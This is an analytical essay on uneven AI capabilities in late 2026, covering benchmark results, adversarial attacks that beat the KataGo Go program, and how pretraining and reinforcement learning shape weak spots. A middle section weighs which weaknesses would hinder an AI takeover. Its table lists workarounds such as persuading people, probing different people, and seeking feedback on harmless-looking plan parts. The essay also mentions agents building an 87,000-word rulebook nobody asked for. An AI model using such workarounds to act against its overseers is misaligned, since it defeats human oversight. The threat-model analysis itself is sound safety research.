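In 2021, models could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short pieces of code. They now write whole programs on their own and prove old conjectures. This is evidence against an assumption behind many plans for the next few years, that AI will improve only at what it already does well. If the trend continues, models will pick up many of the skills they currently lack, and anyone who expects a particular weakness to last should have a reason specific to that weakness. I think this argument is right, but we can't use it to predict when weaknesses will disappear or which will go first.

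The jumps on AIME, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1 are also closer to one independent case than to three, because they all came from one company using one new method between September and December 2024. They do show that one advance can remove several weak spots at once, which is itself worrying.

"Suddenly" is also too strong for most of the record. Only the o3 results fit it. ARC-AGI-2 scores climbed over 20 months, and Olympiad results took a year to go from silver to gold. On ARC-AGI-3, the best scores with the standard software rose from 0.5% in March to about 30% in July, 63% in September and 81% in December. That is very fast, but an observer would have had a few months' notice. If gaps closed in one step, the protective window would end with less warning.

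Some of the rapid improvement came from the test software rather than the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's game score roughly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, but the model had not become three times better at games. This is not very reassuring about takeover, because a system's usual set-up can hide an ability that a small change would reveal. Astra could also build its own tools. In a version of the test that allowed it to write code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

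More specialized help carried over poorly between games. Researchers built extra software for Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. On a variant of one game, the software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the software. If most fixes are like this, people will have to find and repair each weak spot separately.

A more serious objection is that all these tasks are unusually convenient for training. They reach the model as text or grids of numbers, and a program can check the result. Chollet and colleagues name two conditions for reliable automation with current methods: enough knowledge of the subject in the training data, and verifiable feedback. ARC puzzles meet the second condition so well that a developer could generate millions of similar ones and train on them. The foundation suspects that something like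 this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although nobody had told it the mapping or named the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is partial evidence against this objection. Its designers made the private games deliberately different from the public ones so that practice on similar games would help less, but models still mastered them within six months. However, these are small games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. A takeover would involve tasks much more like persuading a suspicious official over several weeks, which has neither.

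Choosing examples afterwards also skews the picture, because people remember the dramatic closures. A fair test would take a list of weak spots from, say, 2023 and count how many have since closed. ARC and the Olympiad do well by this standard, since researchers had named both as challenges for AI years before any system met them. But lists of famous breakthroughs leave out the weak spots that remain, such as miscounting objects in pictures.

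Each new version of ARC reopened the gap. At medium effort, the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The leading models started below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a few months after GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2. Models may have learned the format of each version better than the ability it was meant to test. But the foundation also designs each version around what current models cannot do, so a low starting score is almost guaranteed. In 2024 Chollet said that general AI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

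ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether models can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. Most people find that hard too. If the test is also hard for ordinary people, one explanation would be that the foundation is running out of simple puzzles that people can solve and the best models can't.

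## Which weak spots remain in late 2026?

Researchers now have to search for simple questions that the best models get wrong. They still find weak spots, mostly when models have to look closely at images, learn on the job, use judgment or notice their own mistakes. Models are getting better at images very quickly. Their ability to notice their own mistakes is harder to measure, and it probably matters most for a takeover.

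### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* began with elementary AI mistakes that people had posted on social media. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least three of four human raters got it right and at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question, for example by renaming the people in it or changing the layout of a picture. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four.

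Each of 18 models had six tries at every prompt, without tools. The simplest score is the share of correct tries. A stricter score estimates how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, which takes sixteen successes in a row. If a model got a prompt right c times out of six, the chance that four tries picked at random from those six are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

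C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four tries from c. The result is 1 for six correct tries, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. A family's score is the product of the values for its four prompts, so one mistake in 24 tries cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | One try | Sixteen in a row | Sixteen in a row, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
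| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra fails the same few prompts nearly every time. If its mistakes fell at random, its strict score would be about 70% (0.978^16), but the real score is much higher. With four tries at each prompt, it would still solve only 97.9% of them, so trying again hardly helps. Other models also make mistakes that come and go, which on average account for about half of their shortfall on the strict measure.

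Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they succeed at least once in nearly every family. But that standard is very easy to meet, requiring only one success in sixteen tries across four different prompts. Astra almost never solves about 2% of the individual prompts, which looks like a small but real gap.

Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of four spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while mistakes on the other three were rare. Using a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the models failed on different prompts.

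About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Most often the model misjudged a position, direction or path, or it miscounted. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A likely reason is that more thinking can't recover a detail the model misread.

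Newer models have improved at vision much faster. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the vision questions, and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. The score rose from 33.4% to 74.3% on spatial questions, but only from 81.5% to 83.3% on reasoning and language. Most of the improvement was therefore where the older model was weakest. The two versions came out at most about three and a half months apart, since both were released after the researchers finished writing the prompts in late July, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

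The way the questions were chosen could make progress look faster than it is. If a test consists of questions that certain models failed, later models will tend to look better than those models partly by luck. This hardly affects the comparison between the two Fables, since neither was among the models used to select the questions. Fable 5.1 also refused to answer more often, but counting every refusal and technical failure as correct still leaves a gain of 22 points on the strict measure. Some of this gain was catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra was already ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI's models improved too, with the shortfall on vision falling from 26 points for GPT-6 Astra to 10 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

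The human raters averaged 90.8% on the 136 original questions. Twelve of the 18 models beat that on a single try, so the test as a whole no longer shows a weak spot in the best models. People may still be ahead on picture questions, where the raters did best and the models did worst.

The comparison with people is rough. The raters answered each original question once and never saw the variants. They scored only 80.3% before the researchers removed questions that were flawed or that people found hard. The researchers also chose questions that some model had answered incorrectly, which probably made the test unusually hard for AI. Finally, the raters never had to be right sixteen times in a row. Someone who made random mistakes at their rate would manage that about 21% of the time, though a person who saw the same question four times would presumably remember the answer.

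### Pictures that need a second look

Models did far worse on ActiveVision, a test that Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Exam for Active Observers*. One task is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Another is to follow a tangled rope from one end and list the labels along it. People do these tasks by looking at the picture again and again. A model that summarized the picture once in words and then worked from the summary would lose the details it needed.

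The test has 17 kinds of task with five pictures each. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%, with little difference between them.

Tools helped, but agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs still scored only 24.7% to 50.6%. The programs were unreliable on realistic pictures, and the agents often didn't notice when a program had gone wrong.

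These scores date from July 2026, and both companies have released several models since then. Models have improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3 and other visual questions, so today's best models probably also do better on ActiveVision, but it is hard to guess by how much.

### Taste, judgment and unnoticed mistakes

Ethan Mollick used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that the remaining faults are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

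In one project, Mollick had Fable recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched the 35 major works on the reading list, wrote the course website and had other agents check its claims. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and when Fable first tried to make something more beautiful, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable noticed none of these problems itself, though it could fix each one in minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

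Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether such a fault is an AI weakness, a difference in taste or a poor instruction. The evidence is also one person's experience with a handful of projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Another of Mollick's projects suggests that Fable has trouble judging how much effort a task deserves. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), reports that Fable and a group of other agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The quality was uneven, so Mollick told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had. A few days later, he found that they had created a bureaucracy for the job, with 87,000 words of rules. Fable can still run a large project,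 though. The same article reports that it directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, most wrong answers came without a warning. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so the figures can't show whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

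Models may also misjudge how people think. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychology experiments about everyday reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. It measured agreement with R², which is 1 when the models' average answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's. The best models reached 0.59 on text and 0.43 on video, while two halves of the human participants agreed with each other at above 0.9. Models were improving much more slowly at this than at mathematics and coding.

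That is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem, because many of the questions have no correct answer. The main comparison also used the models' own answers, and a model might be able to predict what most people would say and still answer differently. The newest models in the study were from April 2026.

### Memory and learning on the job

New employees usually learn from their mistakes, and today's agents mostly imitate this by keeping notes. The model's weights stay fixed, while the surrounding software saves facts, lessons and reusable procedures and later adds the relevant ones to the model's context. This can work very well within one task, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

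Learning a job over many assignments looks harder. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 five-level tasks from 89 professional roles. An agent must pass each level before trying the next, and later levels build on earlier work. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Telling a system what it got wrong and letting it revise once added 5.3 percentage points for the median system.

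These scores reflect both how difficult the work is and how well the agent learns from it. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks, close to the best system's results. The test also lets agents start at a later level, so researchers could measure learning separately by comparing agents with and without experience of the earlier levels.

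Researchers are increasingly testing whether AI systems can learn on the job. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that test whether agents learn from one task to the next, in areas such as software, forecasting and strategy games. *Continual Learning Exam* also suggests using its tasks to train models. Developers will soon have many ways to measure this weakness and train models on it, as they did with abstract puzzles. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the 47.7% figure may already be out of date.

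None of these tests involves a robot, and Mollick's definition of expert-level AI excludes physical work. But Zhang and colleagues list robotics and manufacturing among the uses that require a system to keep checking what it sees. If models still struggle to do that, the weakness would probably affect robots too.

### Which of these would hinder a takeover?

The table gives a tentative judgment on whether each weak spot would hinder a takeover attempt and how a system might work around it.

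| Weak spot | Would it hinder an attempt? | Possible workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracing in pictures | Probably not | Work through text and software instead |
| Taste | Probably not | Copy what people already like |
| Physical work | Perhaps, more for keeping control than for seizing it | Hire or persuade people |
| Predicting people's judgments | Perhaps, for persuasion and concealment | Try different approaches on different people |
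| Judging how much effort to spend | Perhaps, since wasted activity costs time and attracts attention | Set fixed limits in advance |
| Learning on the job | Probably, if the attempt takes months | Keep detailed notes |
| Noticing one's own mistakes | Probably | Use outside checks where they exist |

Unlike the others, the last weakness can undermine the workarounds for the rest. An agent that can't count mugs could write a program to count them, but this only works if it realizes it needs one and can tell when the program is wrong. On ActiveVision, the agents had such programs and still often accepted bad results. Asking another model may not help much if both have the same blind spots, although the evidence for shared blind spots comes mostly from simple questions about pictures.

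In Mollick's projects, a person noticed what was wrong and told the system. A system acting against people's wishes couldn't show them its whole plan and ask for comments. It might still get useful feedback by asking about the parts that look harmless.

An AI's poor self-checking would protect people more against some parts of a takeover attempt than others. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, and a proof checker rejects a faulty proof. In persuasion and concealment, the first sign of a mistake may be that someone has become suspicious, and by then it may be too late to correct it. AI research falls in between, because code either runs or fails, but a poor choice of research question can take months to show. Research agents are also improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person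 two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

It is unclear how hard this weakness will be to fix. Fable could repair its faults within minutes of being told about them, which suggests that it already had most of the ability it needed. If so, training a model to review its own work more critically might be enough. But in the *Continual Learning Exam*, most systems gained little even from detailed feedback on their failures, so they would have needed more than the ability to notice their mistakes. Mollick, quoted in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026), calls the present phase exciting but wonders, "a bit anxiously, how long it will last".

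## Do systems that already beat humans keep weak spots?

General AI models are too new to show whether a weak spot can survive years of superhuman performance. Programs that play Go and chess are a better test, because they overtook the best human players long ago and their developers have kept improving them. In both games, people have found positions that humans can judge easily but the programs can't.

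### How a poor player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

David Wu published KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, in 2019. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. The search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo needs only about 128 visits to play better than any human.

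In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the attacker, to beat the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo so that it could not learn from its losses, and had the attacker play it repeatedly. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker started against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began winning.

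The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early, and the researchers blocked that with a hand-written rule. They then repeated the training and got a much more serious attack, which won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

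The attacker is bad at Go. It ranked as a novice after playing more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server. Against KataGo, it gives up most of the board and builds a small group that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually has several chances to save the ring with a simple move, but it rates its chance of winning above 99% and plays elsewhere. Its estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

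People can do this too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a leading KataGo-based bot without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always win the game for a human professional. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

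Ordinary good play gets much worse results. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). But Shin received two extra stones, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin won the second game by protecting the early lead these stones gave him and avoiding complicated fights.

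One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objects that a KataGo-style training program discovered the strategy, at considerable expense, and people merely carried it out. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that people are better at Go than the AI systems.

### Why KataGo misjudged the ring

Wu gives a likely explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. For example, one stone might pass on a count of three liberties to the east, and the next would add its own before passing on the new total.

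This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, messages can travel all the way round and count the same liberties two or three times, so a group that is about to die looks very safe. When Wu edited the board to break the ring, the misjudgement disappeared, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

He also estimated that large rings of this kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games, fixing the problem would improve its record by less than one game in a thousand. Self-play therefore barely rewarded the network for learning a more complicated way of counting.

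### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which Wu had already introduced, was to start some of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. The share of such games was 0.08% in December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can connect distant points on the board directly.

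The first two defences stopped the original attack almost completely. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
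| Nine-round arms race | 81% | 512 | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the researchers gave the transformer little training and adapted an attacker that already had far more training. Adapting the attacker took less computation than training the transformer.

Most of the new attacks still used rings, but changed their size, their position or the arrangement of stones inside them. A person would find them all about equally easy to stop. The 91% attack was different in kind. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

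The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games when the defended program used 512 visits won only 4% when it used 4,096. The arms race also produced lasting improvements, since each version of KataGo could still beat all the earlier attackers. This counts against one commenter's suggestion that such training would go in circles, with the program learning to avoid rings in one corner and forgetting about the others. KataGo seems to have kept its defences against the attacks it had seen, but training on them did too little to protect it from new ones.

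The transformer result also complicates Wu's explanation. A transformer doesn't have to pass messages from neighbour to neighbour, yet the original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games without any adaptation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. Both types of network could still be vulnerable partly because rings were rare in the training games.

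Later work has reduced the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the ring attack than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed network was still vulnerable. KataGo began switching to stronger transformer networks in the summer of 2026, but its developers don't claim in the release announcements to have fixed the ring problem. The 2024 experiments suggest that a proper test would require training a new attacker against these networks, since the old attackers could fail even if the weakness remained.

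### Chess engines and blocked positions

Chess engines have trouble with some positions where neither side can make progress. In one test position from *Diversifying AI* (2023), Black has five rooks and a bishop, while White has only a king and pawns. The position is a draw because the pawns are locked together and Black's own bishop, which can't move, blocks the rooks' way out. An engine that relies heavily on counting pieces will rate it as an easy win for Black. Looking further ahead may not help, since Black keeps the extra pieces in every continuation.

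The same problem occurs in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated its advantage at +7, where +3 means a better than 99% chance of winning. Its rating stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw.

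Newer engines have fixed part of this. Stockfish had used a neural network since version 12 but still misjudged the fortress. Leela, using a transformer, did better. But the people who trained that transformer chose the game to illustrate its strengths, so we can't tell from it how many other fortresses Leela would recognize. Stronger opponents have exposed engines' mistakes before. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes how Stockfish 8 misjudged two positions that decided a game against AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program.

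### Visible and hidden weaknesses

Some weaknesses show up in ordinary use, while others stay hidden until someone searches for them. Go programs have had both kinds. They used to misread ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn in their first lessons. Ladders are common and can decide a game, so the problem was obvious, and Wu gave KataGo a separate hand-written program to read them. He also added practice positions for some complicated openings that KataGo played badly. But enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years, and nobody is known to have exploited the ring problem in that time.

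Most known weak spots in today's general models, such as miscounting objects and failing to notice mistakes, are visible without training an attacker to find them. The Go results are therefore poor evidence that these weaknesses will last, but they do suggest that a system could lose all its visible weaknesses and still have hidden ones.

A visible weakness could spoil a takeover attempt on its own, because the system would run into it while working. A hidden one would usually matter only if people found it and steered the system into it, and they might not have time. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, could train their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, with no limit on how many games it lost while learning.

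But a weakness that rarely shows up in training may show up often in a takeover attempt. Rings had little effect on KataGo's results because they rarely came up in its ordinary games. A system trying to seize control would be doing something it had never done before, against people reacting in unfamiliar ways, so it might run into several weaknesses even if no one had looked for them.

How far the Go results apply to general AI is also uncertain. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an unusually easy place to make a system robust, because there are few legal moves and the program trains against an opponent from the start. Repairs that fail there may well fail in messier settings. But KataGo learned only Go, mostly by playing copies of itself, while general models learn from a huge range of human writing and tasks. Wu's repair was also modest, using less than 1% of the practice games.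 The arms race used about 18% and still failed, but Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might succeed.

### Could a general system find its own holes?

KataGo could not change its strategy after losing to the same trick a hundred times. A general system might notice the pattern, read about the attack or take advice. The advice would be short and simple enough for a beginner to follow. Against three of the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues describe, the defender could save the ring by first capturing the small group inside it. Against another, it only had to avoid filling its own last liberty. If a general system could follow such advice, a weakness might last only until someone first exploited it.

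The system must detect a weakness before it can repair it, though. KataGo's estimates showed an almost certain win, so they gave no sign of a problem. More search didn't reliably reveal the mistake either. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search each one with a billion visits, and it chose a losing move every time. Checking with another program might not have helped, because Wu found that several independently trained Go programs also badly misjudged rings.

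A system can look for some mistakes without knowing the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gave chess engines pairs of positions that should receive the same evaluation, and found some pairs whose evaluations differed. For example, if neither side can still castle, a chess position and its mirror image should have the same value. But a mirror test wouldn't necessarily reveal the ring problem in Go. The mirrored board still contains the ring, so a Go program could be equally wrong about both boards and pass the test.

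A more powerful method is for a system to train an attacker against a copy of itself. This kind of training revealed the ring problem, which Wang and colleagues had not known about. But finding attacks this way takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round arms race, it took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Automated AI research might reduce the amount needed.

A failed search for weak spots can also give false reassurance. Three versions of KataGo in the arms race looked fairly safe because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The final attacker beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

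## Does more training even out the profile?

KataGo misjudged rings partly because its practice games rarely contained them. Language models learn from much more varied material, so enough training might eventually cover every weakness, but that depends on the kind of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, improves almost every ability to some degree. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which comes afterwards, mostly improves performance on tasks whose results a program can check.

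### Learning from text and learning from results

In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that this token would have had a higher probability. It does this over trillions of tokens. The usual measure of progress is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

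loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50% after reading the first three words, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 5% it would add 3.00, so better predictions result in a lower loss.

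The training text covers contract law, cooking and most other things that people write about. Predicting it well takes some knowledge of all of them, so nobody has to decide in advance which abilities to train.

Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that pretraining fits the model to a fixed outside dataset, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs. In a common version, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. If two succeed, the average score is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the failed ones are 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

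Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and that initial ability has to come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. A token of text can provide up to about 16 bits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, and it may come only after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

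But the gains can continue for a long time. The Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement, meaning each doubling of training effort adds roughly the same amount to the score. The model is strongest in science, mathematics and coding, where answers are comparatively easy to check.

### How evenly does pretraining help?

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested whether larger pretraining runs close the gaps between subjects. They trained 255 small models on three collections of text, with the largest runs using 100 times as much computation as the smallest. They then compared the loss on one kind of material with the loss on another:

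relative loss = γ × F^Δβ

F is the amount of computation, γ sets the size of the initial gap, and Δβ shows how the gap changes. A negative Δβ means the weaker subject is catching up.

On academic exam questions, the weaker subjects did gain on the stronger ones. With one of the collections, the loss on science and mathematics fell from 2.45 in the smallest runs to 1.56 in the largest, while the loss on the humanities fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The gap between them shrank from 29% to 3%. With a collection taken entirely from the web, the gap narrowed more slowly, from 21% to 12%.

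As models grew, their performance on some regional varieties of English caught up with their performance on American English, but on others it fell further behind. Models improved faster on varieties from places with more English speakers online (a correlation of about 0.82). Held and colleagues conclude that scale is "not a universal equalizer". These models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and the study compared subjects with each other rather than models with people. But the pattern makes sense, because a model can learn only a little about things that rarely appear in its training text.

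Developers can change what the training text contains. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, while better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The runs were small and tested on fairly easy questions. If the result holds for larger models, developers could improve them in many weak subjects by collecting better text, although this is much harder for skills people seldom write down.

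### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small example of a model that is nearly perfect at hard problems but still fails trivial ones. Bhatia trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid.

Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and solved each one with a conventional algorithm. He wrote every solution as a sequence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile moved and a full stop at the end. The model learned to predict the next token, as in ordinary pretraining, with no reinforcement learning.

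The model failed on only two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few unnecessary moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It was confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of more than 97%.

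The cause was the choice of training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none that close.

Every solution in the training data ends with a board one move from completion, so the model had practised that final move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves and never directly after the description of a starting board. What it learned did not carry over to starting boards that were one move from completion.

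Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix this, but someone would have to think of doing so first. We can't infer much from this example about how many such gaps a large commercial model has, since those models learn from far more varied material. But it does explain why a model that succeeds on hard problems can fail on easy ones, since it learns whatever cases its data contain rather than starting with the easy ones, as people normally do.

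### Does training on one task help with others?

If training in one area substantially improves skills in others, developers don't need to find every gap. To test this cleanly, researchers could train some copies of a pretrained model on mathematics or code, leave other copies unchanged, and test them all on unrelated work. Comparisons of commercial models are less conclusive because companies change several things at once.

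GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's overall capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Closed models from the leading companies may behave differently.

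Both comparisons suggest that later training improves a broad range of test scores. They are weaker evidence that these gains carry over to work that is hard to check, because benchmarks need answers that somebody can score. For example, a model could improve on nearly all benchmarks without getting better at long negotiations.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a more direct hint that transfer is limited. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but continued at a steady rate on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test also involves programming, but the model gets only five chances to submit working code and has no outside tools, a set-up that developers had not concentrated on in recent reinforcement learning. If training on code transferred freely, progress on this test should have sped up too, though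 a single test could differ for other reasons.

Similar hints appeared in older models. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes early-2025 models, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, failing simple problems such as a sliding puzzle. According to the essay, direct training would have fixed each failure, but everything else the models had learned was not enough to solve these problems.

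That complaint looks less convincing now that GPT-6 Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Skills appear to transfer well between small games with fixed rules, at least when the model has a record of what it has tried. They transfer less well from text to images. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

### Toner's four reasons to expect lasting gaps

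Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things for a long time. Even if she is right, AI could eventually surpass people at almost everything, and cause great disruption well before then.

One reason more training may not even out the profile is that some work is hard to check. It can take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Planning a child's summer camps is intellectually easy but hard to score, because it depends on dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Toner on this point, since AI's most impressive results were in mathematics, while Mollick's complaints about Claude Fable 5.2 concern taste and judgment. But Mollick rates the model highly overall, which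 suggests its harder-to-check abilities are improving too.

Toner also points to context that nobody can paste into a prompt. A programmer can give a model an entire code base, but a colleague of Toner's who manages university grants has to use several awkward websites, recognize outdated guidance and know whom to ask for an exception. Better memory software solved a simple version of this problem on ARC-AGI-3, but the best agent still cleared fewer than half the levels of the *Continual Learning Exam*, which is closer to a real job. Neither test requires an agent to build relationships in an office over several years.

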